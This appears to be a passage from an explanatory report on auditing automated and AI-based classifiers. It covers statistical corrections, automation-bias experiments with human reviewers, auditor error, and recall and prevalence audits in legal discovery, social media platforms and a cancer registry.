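Zhou and colleagues remeasured SALUS's error rates for each version of the test. After BIRD's maintainers released corrections in November 2025, SALUS flagged 37.2% of the answers, and the new rates gave an estimate of 37%. The old rates would have given about 32%, making the corrections look much more effective. All of these estimates have wide intervals, but they illustrate the risk of applying error rates measured on one version of a test to another.

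The human sample was random, but the paper doesn't say whether the students were blind to SALUS's verdicts. The students also compared their answers with published lists of suspected errors and rechecked any items where the two differed. Other audits of BIRD and a similar test, Spider, reported error rates from 7% to over 50%, partly because they defined errors differently. Using a human sample to correct the program's count can only bring that count into line with the judgments of the people who labelled the sample.

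In *Governance by Evidence* (Veskoukis and Kalles, 2025), an AI pipeline searched 19,405 records of research papers for input variables covered by privacy laws and produced 2,329 pairs of a variable and a law. A reviewer who was blind to the AI's labels and reasoning checked a random sample of 1,000 records, drawn in proportion from two databases. At the pipeline's five steps, the reviewer agreed with 94%, 92%, 76%, 80% and 79% of the results the AI had accepted. Multiplying these rates gives 0.415, and applying that to the 2,329 pairs gives an adjusted count of 967.

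Multiplying the AI's count by the share of its acceptances that were right removes false alarms but doesn't add the papers it missed, as Veskoukis and Kalles acknowledge. In their audit, the AI accepted an estimated 494 papers at the third step, of which 376 were right, but it rejected another 140 that the reviewer would have accepted, so the right total was about 515. Multiplying by 76% lowers the count from 494 to 376, whereas a difference estimator would have raised it to 515. The figure of 967 is best read as a cautious lower estimate.

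*Who Is the Regression About?*, the study of remote jobs on LinkedIn, used a difference estimator for this reason. Its two readers worked from random samples and saw neither the label nor the salary. One reader was a language model, but a person made or settled every final decision. The person checked a random sample of 38 postings that the model had classified as on-site or uninformative, and overturned none of the decisions that mattered.

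The model's labels suggested that remote jobs pay about 9% more than comparable jobs. The corrected figure was about 15%, close to the result from employers' own remote-work field. About 95% of the jobs that the model labeled remote were remote, but it missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked remote. The missed jobs tended to pay more, because better-paid jobs had longer descriptions that mentioned remote work only once. A correction based on error rates would account for the number of jobs the model missed but not for their higher pay. The audit was fairly small, though, and the interval around the corrected figure (about 8% to 21%) includes the original 9%.

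The company would face the same problem if it wanted to know the total value of its errors and the judge tended to miss errors on large invoices. The Rogan–Gladen formula could give the right number of errors, but multiplying that number by the average size of the errors the judge caught would give too low a total. A difference estimator can use the amounts directly, by comparing the error in euros that the auditors find on each sampled invoice with the error that the judge finds.

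### How much reading the judge saves

The saving depends on the correlation *ρ* between the judge's verdicts and the auditors'. When the judge checks far more items than the auditors, the best weighting multiplies the variance by 1 − *ρ*². The number of invoices people must read for a given margin of error shrinks by the same factor. The company's judge has a correlation of 0.61, so the factor is about 0.63 and people could read 940 invoices instead of 1,500.

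Because the formula squares the correlation, a judge that seems reasonably good may save very little labelling. Arawjo simulated audits in which people labelled between 15 and 200 items from a pool of 1,000. When *ρ*² was below about 0.2 (a correlation of 0.45), the judge helped less than having people label 25% more items. He recommends aiming for a *ρ*² of at least 0.4. To cut the reading by 90%, the company would need a judge that disagreed with the auditors about only four or five of the 1,500 invoices.

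Experiments with real labels have also found that weak judges only modestly reduce the number of human labels needed. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used 100 to 500 human judgments from a set of 5,360 comparisons. The language model's preferences correlated only weakly with people's, and PPI++ was only marginally more accurate than using the human judgments alone. The paper's own method did better by relying on the model mainly for comparisons where its preferences tended to match people's. In the LinkedIn study's simulations, the original label made the estimated pay gap no more precise than the audit alone did, unless the label was also used to choose which postings people read. An improved label, which caught 72% of remote jobs instead of 45%, increased precision as much as making the audit about 1.8 times as large.

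*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) found that the saving also depends on how close the compared systems are in quality. When one system is clearly better than another, people need to label only a few items to show it, so automatic scores can save little work. Strong automatic scores save much more when the systems are close.

The company has to choose its sample size before it knows how good the judge will be. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing it, which reduce to the ordinary sample-size formulas when the judge's verdicts are uninformative. If the company planned for 940 readings and the judge turned out useless, the margin of error would be about 1.1 percentage points. A pilot of about 200 invoices would contain only about six errors, too few to measure the correlation well, so it would be safer to plan for a worse judge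 than the pilot suggests.

The judge's list of suspect invoices may be more useful to the company than the smaller margin. Staff who read all 2,280 would find about 1,790 errors to correct, compared with about 70 in the same number of randomly chosen passed invoices. Roughly 1,750 errors would remain among the invoices the judge approved.

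## Experiments on reviewers who do and do not see the system's answer

Experiments suggest that auditors would find fewer errors if the company showed them the system's answer and asked them only to correct it, although the size of the effect varies with the task and the reviewers' experience. Showing the answer would save time, because auditors who work blind spend most of their time entering answers that the system already had right.

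### Labelling with and without suggestions

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured what happens to a model's score when the people who supply the right answers have seen its output. They preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 410 online workers. The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic. Workers could give each excerpt any of 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

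A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw the labels that GPT-4 had suggested, each in a different form:

- a plain list of suggested tags
- the same list with a note that the tags came from AI
- options already highlighted on the form

The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the people's labels using F1, a measure that combines recall with precision, which is the share of the model's labels that people also gave:

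F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen the plain list of its suggestions. GPT-4's answers were the same in both calculations. A second model, Llama 3.1 70B, went from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

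The unaided majority gave only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. The assisted groups gave between 81% and 87%, so knowing that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. Unaided workers found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while workers who saw the plain list found 19.

Workers also took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds without help. The assisted groups may have spent some of the extra time rating the suggestions, as one question asked them to do. Assisted workers felt more confident. They failed simple check questions about as often as the control group, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the result.

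The experiment shows that the score depends heavily on what the workers saw. It can't show that 0.47 is closer to the truth than 0.79, because the labels are subjective, even unaided workers often disagreed about them, and the suggestions may have pointed people to labels they had overlooked. The company should probably expect a smaller effect, because the workers were not specialists and an invoice total leaves less room for interpretation than a person's motives. On the one label where GPT-4 already matched the unaided majority well, its F1 was 0.81 in both conditions.

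A system's suggestions can anchor specialists too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators who identified topics in transcripts agreed with a language model 43.9% of the time when working alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

### Tasks with a right answer

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people a task much closer to reading invoices. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. Experts had already established the right answers. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes a language model had made in earlier work.

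| Error in the suggested figure | Share caught | Similar error on an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | 1,480 read as 1,840 |
| Right number from the wrong cell | about 77% | Subtotal taken for the total |
| Number that breaks the task's rules | 31% | Printed due date that a contract overrides |

If the company's auditors performed like the participants and all 45 errors in the sample were wrong digits, they would find about 37 and report an error rate of 2.5% instead of 3%. If all 45 broke a rule, they would find 14 and report 0.9%. But every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors people who saw no suggestions would have missed. The rule errors were hard to find, so anchoring may explain only part of why participants found so few of them.

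Beck and colleagues also tested other possible influences on reviewers. It made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help. Participants who had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer of them. Participants with a low opinion of AI caught more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct answers, so the result of an unblinded audit would depend partly on how the auditors felt about AI.

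Doctors have shown larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from a fictitious new AI product they believed was real. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The suggestions' error rate was far higher than the company's 3%, so the radiologists had more reason to become suspicious than the company's auditors would.

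Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's diagnoses for six written cases, and the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the six. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave the first group an average score of 84.9% and the second 73.3%. Here too, nobody worked without AI advice, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice but not with no advice.

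*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include that comparison. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. This is evidence that some experts can resist a wrong suggestion, but 30 readings are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study did not resist. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* found no significant effect on the overall categories radiologists assigned, although residents tended to give higher likelihood scores with AI.

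### When suggestions improve the work

Several studies have found that people do better work when they see a system's answer. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of copying data from medical studies into six systematic reviews. Either the language model Claude extracted the data and a person checked it, or people did everything. Adjudicators who were blind to the method found errors in 9.0% of the AI-assisted data and 11.0% of the human-only data. The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The abstract describes a parallel-group comparison and doesn't mention randomisation, so other differences between the groups could have contributed to these results.

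A small randomised trial of medical coding suggests the same. In *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025), 15 coders assigned diagnosis codes to hospital notes with and without software that suggested codes. Accuracy was 67% with suggestions and 62% without on long notes, and 70% and 60% on short ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the coders took 46% less time over the long notes when they had suggestions. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, AI assistance raised the share of cancers that senior residents detected from 55.4% to 64.1%. Consultants improved by only two points, which could have been chance.

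Non-experts don't always accept bad suggestions either. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found that students who received suggested labels were more accurate and corrected many of the wrong suggestions.

Showing reviewers the system's answers can improve the records and still make an audit underestimate the system's errors. Suppose a clerk working alone gets 4% of invoices wrong. With the system's answers on screen, the clerk accepts the 97% that are right and notices half of the 3% that are wrong. Only 1.5% of the finished invoices contain an error, so the company should let its clerks see the answers. But an auditor who worked this way would report a system error rate of 1.5% when the true rate was 3%.

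An unblinded check can nevertheless find errors that a blind one misses, particularly when the blind reader has overlooked something. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project in which people labelled more than 10,000 items for what each revealed about the speaker. The annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own judgments, and an expert then reviewed disagreements. In several cases the model was right and the annotators had missed a clue, such as an Italian remark that something didn't look vegetarian. People reading thousands of items can easily miss such a remark, and nobody would have looked at it again if the model hadn't marked it.

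The annotators still made their first judgments without seeing the model's answers, so the project could measure the model against those judgments and then use it to improve them. Showing people a model's answers can also introduce errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-ray images, saw an AI's opinion and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students.

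### The auditors' own mistakes

Blindness stops the system's answer from influencing auditors, but they can still be wrong. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) describes experienced barristers sorting documents for an Irish lawsuit worth about $1 billion. The barristers worked in pairs, and each also read 10% of their partner's documents. Although each pair received the same briefing, agreement on relevance ranged from 56% to 97% across twelve reviews.

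In five of the reviews, more senior solicitors who knew the case well also read the shared documents, and they disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other. Many disagreements were large. When reviewers graded documents for one category on a four-step scale, they differed by two or more steps on about a fifth of the documents.

Harbison and colleagues report that reviewers also lost track of the criterion more often as a review went on. In one four-person review, a barrister was still marking 97% of a batch as relevant when two colleagues at the same stage had dropped to 15% and 3%. Fatigue may play a part, but the researchers often saw reviewers develop their own rule from documents they had already read, and rest wouldn't correct that. The researchers observed only one lawsuit and did not run a controlled experiment.

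Incentives can push reviewers' mistakes in one direction. A reviewer who checks the discarded documents for the side that ran the search has a reason to find few relevant ones, because each one lowers the search's measured recall. For one category, two such checks estimated the same software's recall at 67% and 93%, while a test that also counted relevant documents the reviewers had mislabelled estimated it at 43%. Shuffling passed and flagged invoices together makes this kind of leniency harder.

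Reading an invoice requires less judgment than deciding whether a document is relevant, but people still make slips. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports that staff entered under 0.03% of values wrongly at two of four research sites, and 1.5% and 2.1% at the other two. If the company's auditors mistyped 1% of fields, they would make a mistake on about 3% of invoices, because each has three fields. Their slips would then cause about as many disagreements with the system as the system's own errors would.

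People also tend to miss things that seldom appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed luggage. Something similar may happen in document review. Harbison and colleagues noticed that barristers seemed more willing to call a borderline document relevant when their software gave them batches with many relevant documents. The study compared two different programs, so the number of relevant documents may not have been the only cause.

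The invoice audit largely avoids this problem because its auditors enter the details of every invoice instead of searching for errors. An auditor asked 1,500 times whether anything was wrong would almost always find nothing, and might stop looking closely. In a legal search, the auditor has to spot the rare relevant document, so working blind doesn't remove the problem. Adding documents from the pile marked relevant makes relevant documents less rare in the sample, but if they are much more common than in ordinary work, reviewers could become too willing to call documents relevant.

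### How auditor error changes the result

Suppose the auditors catch 90% of the system's errors. They miss the other 10% because the invoice misleads them in the same way, for example by making a subtotal look like the total. They also wrongly fault 1% of the invoices that the system read correctly. If the true error rate is *e*, the rate they measure is

measured rate = 0.9*e* + 0.01(1 − *e*)

This is the equation behind the Rogan–Gladen correction, with the auditors in place of the machine judge. In a sample of 1,500 passed invoices, it gives these averages:

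| True error rate | Real errors found | Correct invoices faulted | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 135.0 | 13.5 | 9.9% |
| 3% | 40.5 | 14.6 | 3.7% |
| 0.3% | 4.1 | 15.0 | 1.3% |
| 0% | 0 | 15.0 | 1.0% |

The two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true error rate is about 9%. Below that, the audit overstates the system's error rate, by a larger proportion as the system improves. At a true rate of 3%, the measured rate is about a fifth too high. At 0.3%, it is more than four times the true rate, and nearly four in five of the reported errors are the auditors' mistakes.

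The confidence interval doesn't account for this problem because it reflects only sampling error. If an audit reported 19 errors in 1,500 invoices, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 0.8% to 2.0%, which excludes the true rate of 0.3%. A larger sample would narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

### Remedies and what they cost

The remedy that takes the least work is to have a second person review only the invoices on which the auditor and the system disagree. At a 3% error rate, the sample would contain about 55 of these. This person sees the invoice and both answers, with the answers in random order, without being told which came from the system. This works well for amounts and dates, but with longer answers the writing style may reveal the source.

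Hiding the source of each answer from the adjudicator is more important here than in ordinary work. The system is right on 97% of all passed invoices, so deferring to it is usually sensible. But it is right on only about 15 of the 55 disputed invoices, so an adjudicator who favoured its answer would mostly dismiss real errors. The expert in Redgrave's study faced the same risk when he reconsidered his decisions after seeing the AI tool's reasoning.

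A perfect adjudicator would remove all the wrongly faulted invoices, lowering the measured rate from 3.7% to 2.7% when the true rate was 3%, and from 1.3% to 0.27% when it was 0.3%. Both results are slightly low because the adjudicator reviews only disagreements and never sees the invoices on which the auditor and the system gave the same wrong answer.

Double reading can catch some of these errors. Two auditors read every sampled invoice independently, and a third person settles any difference among their readings and the system's. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* describes a similar method for entering data, called double entry. According to *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, earlier research found double entry far better at reducing errors than visual checking, in which someone compares the entered values with the form. An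 auditor who sees the system's answer beside the scan is essentially doing visual checking.

If each auditor independently missed 10% of errors, only 1% of errors would get past both, and the audit would measure a true error rate of 3% as about 2.97%. If the same invoices misled both auditors, the measured rate would stay at 2.7%, as with one auditor. The real result is probably in between, because a subtotal that one careful reader mistakes for a total may well mislead another.

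Double reading requires another 1,500 readings. Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry*, call double entry the gold standard but laborious. The company could instead use the same labour to read 3,000 invoices once, which would cut the margin of error from 0.86 to 0.61 percentage points. At a 3% error rate, that reduction is worth about as much as recovering the last 0.3 points through double reading. Double reading is easier to justify when each missed error is dangerous or the right answer is often open to dispute.

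A model could replace the second reader, but that would shift some of the work to the third. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. Screening with AI needed half as many independent human readings and detected about as many cancers, but it sent 38% more cases to arbitration. In an audit, the model might also make the same mistakes as the system.

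The company could also have a second auditor read a tenth of the sample, or 150 invoices, as the Irish project did. This would show whether the two auditors were applying different rules, though it wouldn't correct the other 1,350. Harbison and colleagues found that the overlap quickly revealed when someone was drifting but didn't stop the drift, so the company would have to compare the results every few days and brief the auditors again when their results diverged.

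The company can measure the auditors' errors directly by mixing in invoices whose right answers it has already established, without telling the auditors which they are. Schroeder and colleagues hid two questions with known answers in each worker's set of twenty, and workers failed 11.6% of them. The researchers had chosen questions on which nearly everyone agreed, so the test could detect inattention but not difficulty with harder cases. Using the company's corrected invoices from the flagged group as test items would have a similar weakness if their errors were easier to see.

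Measuring an auditor's error rates precisely takes many test items. With 50 known system errors, a catch rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. If an auditor wrongly faulted three of 300 invoices known to be right, the rate would be 1%, with an interval from 0.3% to 2.9%. That would be too uncertain to correct a measured rate of 1.3%, so for a very accurate system the company should rely on adjudication and use test items to find auditors who need help.

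Finally, the company can report how often its auditors agreed, but a simple percentage is misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two auditors each fault 45 of the same 1,500 invoices, and only 22 of those are on both lists. They agree on 96.9% of invoices, although each confirms fewer than half of the errors the other found. Two people who faulted 3% of invoices at random would agree 94.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the auditors achieved:

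*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (96.9 − 94.2)/(100 − 94.2), or about 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The company should also report the number of errors on both lists, which is even easier to understand.

Agreement is informative only if the auditors worked independently. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) describes an early study in which people who edited a program's grammatical labels agreed with one another more than people who labelled the text from scratch. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, all five workers endorsed 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided and 38% when the form had already highlighted them. An audit report that gave only the higher agreement would make reviewers who had seen the system's answers look more reliable.

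## What audits of working systems have found

In the 1980s, two lawyers believed their searches had found more than 75% of the documents they needed, but blind samples put the figure at about 20%. British Columbia's cancer registry expected a language model to recognise 98% of reportable tumours, but a blind audit found it recognised 85%. The evidence about social media platforms and AI note-taking for doctors is harder to interpret. The platforms sample what people see but don't say whether their reviewers are blind, and the main evaluations of AI notes either were not blind or did not use real visits.

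### Legal document search

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied a database of just under 40,000 documents that lawyers were using to defend a large corporate lawsuit. The database ran on STAIRS, IBM software that found documents containing particular words. Two lawyers made 51 requests, and paralegals turned each into a search, which they revised until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

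Blair and Maron then estimated how many relevant documents each search had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents in the database were relevant, so a random sample of all the documents the search had not retrieved would have contained very few relevant ones. They instead drew random samples from the parts of the remaining database that seemed most likely to contain relevant documents. They gave the samples to the lawyers, who did not know that the searches had missed these documents.

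They calculated results for 40 requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. On average, 79% of the documents a search retrieved were relevant, but recall was only 20%, and just one search reached the 75% target. Like a company that sees only its dashboard, the lawyers saw only what the searches had retrieved. Most of it was useful, and nothing in it showed how much was missing.

The 20% figure is best read as a maximum because the samples excluded the parts of the database that looked unpromising. Suppose a search found 20 relevant documents and, based on the samples, missed an estimated 80. If the unsampled parts contained another 80, the true recall would be 11%, not 20%. Blair and Maron acknowledge that they may not have found even half of the missing documents.

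The searches failed mainly because people describe the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about a particular accident, but people involved in it tended to call it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". For another request, the paralegals used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that retrieved relevant documents. When the lawyers ran five of the searches themselves, their average recall was 15%, compared with the paralegals' 11%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

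This was one lawsuit, and the software is now very old. But Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, cite later tests of keyword searches in which average recall was 57%, 22% and 24% in three successive years. They also cite an experiment in which most participants thought they had found 51–60% of the relevant documents, when average recall was 7%.

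Such studies are expensive. Blair and Maron's took eight people six months and cost almost half a million dollars. A court can order a much smaller audit, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia did in the peanut farmers' case in 2020. Its order applies whether people or software sorted the documents. An expert first reads 300 documents from the pile marked relevant. The side handing over documents then chooses a sample from the other pile large enough to estimate recall within three percentage points at 95% confidence, up to a maximum of 2,500 documents.

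The limit can easily matter. Suppose a review marks 50,000 of 500,000 documents as relevant, and the expert agrees about 270 of the 300 sampled, which implies that the review found 45,000 relevant documents. If 2% of the other 450,000 are also relevant, the review missed 9,000 and its recall is 83%. Reading a sample of 2,500 of those 450,000 would give a margin of error of about 3.8 percentage points on recall. Reducing the margin to three points would require reading about 4,200.

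The order's blinding is also flawed. The expert must read both samples mixed together, but the size of the second is set only after someone has reviewed the first. An expert who read the 300 documents in the first sample separately could work out where they came from. Drawing 2,500 documents from the second pile at the start would avoid this. The order also allows the expert to be a lawyer who worked on the original review and might remember some of the documents.

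The court considered a recall estimate of 70% to 80% consistent with an adequate review, but it also wanted the two sides to consider how important the missed documents were. The side that ran the review has to hand over any relevant documents found in the samples, unless they are legally privileged, along with a table of the expert's decisions. This lets the other side see whether the review missed near-duplicates of documents it already had or an entire subject.

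The order's frame leaves out documents that keywords had already excluded, which is worrying given how badly keywords performed in Blair and Maron's study. If keywords kept 70% of the relevant documents and the review found 70% of those, the combined recall would be only 49%. Grossman and Cormack therefore recommend sampling every place where a relevant document could have been lost:

- 400 documents that the review marked relevant
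- 400 that human reviewers rejected
- 1,600 that the software set aside
- another 1,600 that keywords excluded, if the lawyers used keywords

Even these samples give only a rough limit when relevant documents are rare. If the expert found none in a sample of 1,600, up to 0.23% of that pile could still be relevant. In a pile of a million documents, that would be 2,300.

#### Elusion-only tests

Many reviews use software that ranks documents by learning from people's decisions. Reviewers read the documents at the top, and the software adjusts its ranking, until they find few new relevant ones and stop. Lawyers often validate the result with an elusion test, which samples only the documents left unread.

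Sampling the documents that software set aside unread can't detect relevant documents that people read and wrongly rejected. ACEDS reports that in the Redgrave study of a regulatory investigation, a sample of the unread documents contained no relevant ones, so the software reported 100% recall. A blind expert then reviewed a random sample of the whole collection, which put the recall of the full process at 64%. Reviewers had rejected most of the relevant documents that were missed, since the software had set aside few, if any.

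ACEDS also cites a 2024 comparison based on a real review of 169,000 documents. In five instances, the elusion test gave a recall estimate 16 to 36 percentage points higher than a test that sampled every pile, with the largest gap between 91% and 55%. These five may not be typical, since ACEDS describes them only as "some instances". The article's author has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, and two of the comparison's authors own the trademark for a method of reviewing documents. But the basic objection to the elusion test doesn't depend on trusting any of them, because it follows from how the test draws its sample.

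Judges in two large U.S. cases, about assaults on Uber passengers and the price of insulin, rejected proposals to use only an elusion test. They also required samples of the documents marked relevant and those rejected by reviewers, along with the unread documents. This followed a 2018 order in a case about chicken prices, which used samples of 500, 500 and 2,000 documents from those groups, respectively. The judge in the insulin case said she was reluctant to impose one side's methods on the other but was concerned about "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". The court in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* was less demanding, so there is no single standard for AI review.

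The lawyers need different samples when a language model classifies every document itself. If nobody overrules it, all the relevant documents it missed are in its discard pile, and the lawyers can estimate how many there are from a random sample of that pile. They also need a sample of the documents it marked relevant, because some of those will be irrelevant. If people then read the documents marked relevant and reject some, the lawyers need a sample of those rejections too.

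### Online platforms

Facebook and YouTube remove posts and videos that break their rules, but the number they remove doesn't show how many they missed. User reports don't show this either, because people may not report content they enjoy or don't recognise as a violation. So both platforms also sample what people view.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls its measure prevalence:

prevalence = estimated views of violating content / estimated total views

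Staff draw a sample of views, look at the content and decide whether it broke the rules. Because they sample views, a post that a million people saw is a million times as likely to be included as one that a single person saw. The invoice company could do the same by sampling euros instead of invoices, so that an error on a large invoice would count for more.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives these recent changes:

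| Content | Platform | Late 2025 (Q4) | Mid-2026 (Q2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content | Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content | Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and intervals this narrow require very large or well-targeted samples. A simple random sample would need more than a million views to measure a rate of 0.075% within 0.005 percentage points. Meta reduces the work by sampling more heavily where it expects violations, as Pinterest does in the system Dobi and colleagues describe. For the rarest violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit.

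Meta also estimates that about 91% of its removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram are correct. These figures correspond to the flagged row in the invoice company's table, while prevalence is closer to the passed row. Prevalence doesn't match that row exactly because it includes views of content that Meta later caught and removed. High prevalence could therefore mean that the system misses many violations or finds them too slowly.

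Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* reports a violative view rate, the share of views that were of violating videos, which the company calculates by sampling views and sending the videos to reviewers. The rate fell from 0.63–0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024. Google changed its methods during that period, so the figures may not all be comparable, but a fall this large probably reflects a real improvement.

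#### Are the reviewers blind?

In describing its method, neither company says whether reviewers can see what the automated systems decided. Meta says that two people may label the same sample, with a third to settle disagreements, but this doesn't establish that any of them are blind to the automated decision. Reviewers also know that someone had viewed every item in the sample, so no system had blocked it by then. That could make them more inclined to approve it.

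Meta's figures show how much the reviewers affect the result. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better measurement rather than an increase in views of such content. In the next quarter, the measured rates of nudity and violent content rose on both Facebook and Instagram. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes this largely to changes in how Meta trained reviewers and organised their work. The same kind of change seems to have raised Instagram's nudity figure again at the end of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%.

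These shifts are much larger than the confidence intervals, which cover only sampling error. Meta could separate a change in its reviewers from a change in its content by having the newly trained reviewers relabel part of an old sample. If they found more violations in it than the previous reviewers had, the difference would show how much of the rise came from the new training.

In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company was starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect the change. Those reports then showed the fall in nudity on Facebook, which Meta credits to using language models to find violations. Meta may well be right, but if it also started using language models to measure violations in the same period, some of the fall could be due to the new measurement. If similar models both remove content and label the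 samples, they will also tend to miss the same violations, and prevalence will look lower than it is. Meta could check for this with blind human labels on a random part of each sample.

#### What counts as a violation

Meta's measure covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views. It excludes private conversations, so it can't show how much abuse people receive in messages. YouTube's rate excludes spam.

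Both rates also depend on the companies' own rules. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised the violative view rate in 2025. Videos that people were already watching became violations. A platform could also lower its rate by allowing more kinds of content.

The definition matters a great deal for misinformation. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it could not provide prevalence figures for misinformation in the same way as for content that breaks its Community Standards. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* estimated prevalence by sampling posts in proportion to how many people saw them and having professional fact-checkers judge each one. It found false or misleading information in 12% of the sampled posts on YouTube,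 15% on Facebook and 25% on TikTok.

The 12% is over a hundred times YouTube's violative view rate, but the two figures don't contradict each other. Science Feedback sampled only posts about selected topics of public interest, where misinformation is more likely, and a misleading video doesn't necessarily break YouTube's rules. Google's figure measures how often the platform fails to enforce its rules, while Science Feedback's measures how much misleading material people see on those topics.

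### The British Columbia Cancer Registry

The registry collects information on every reportable tumour in the province, meaning every tumour that belongs in its database. Since 2020, a rule-based program called eMaRC has selected pathology reports that may describe one. It selects about 127,000 reports a year. Experts read them all and found that about 38,000 were not reportable. The registry introduced a language model to take over this review.

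Gondara and colleagues designed their audit of the model like a clinical trial that tests whether a new treatment works as well as an existing one. They used an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the model and the experts differ by at least a set margin, here two percentage points. The model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. With an ordinary statistical test, a poor model could pass simply because reviewers checked too few reports to detect a difference.

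They calculated the sample size with a standard formula for trials:

*N* = 2 × ((*z*₁ + *z*₂)/*δ*)² × *p*(1 − *p*)

*δ* is the two-point margin, written as 0.02, and *p* is the experts' expected accuracy, 98%. The first *z* is 1.96, for a 5% significance level. The second is also 1.96, and is meant to give a model as good as the experts a 97.5% chance of passing. The result is

2 × (3.92/0.02)² × 0.98 × 0.02 = 1,506 reports

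At one minute per report, the whole sample would take the experts about 25 hours, or roughly two hours for each of the twelve monthly parts.

The formula doesn't fit the registry's situation perfectly. It is for a trial that compares two groups of patients, each with its own sampling error, whereas the model and the experts read the same reports. The experts' answers also serve as the reference judgments, so the experts are right by definition, and the audit measures how often the model agrees with them.

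The first audit found much worse performance than the test had suggested:

| Type of report | Accuracy in the test | Accuracy in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable | 98% | 85% |
| Non-reportable | 90% | 70% |

Gondara and colleagues don't give the number of reports of each type. If about 1,000 of the 1,506 were reportable, the margin of error on the 85% would be a little over two points, so chance could not explain a fall of 13 points.

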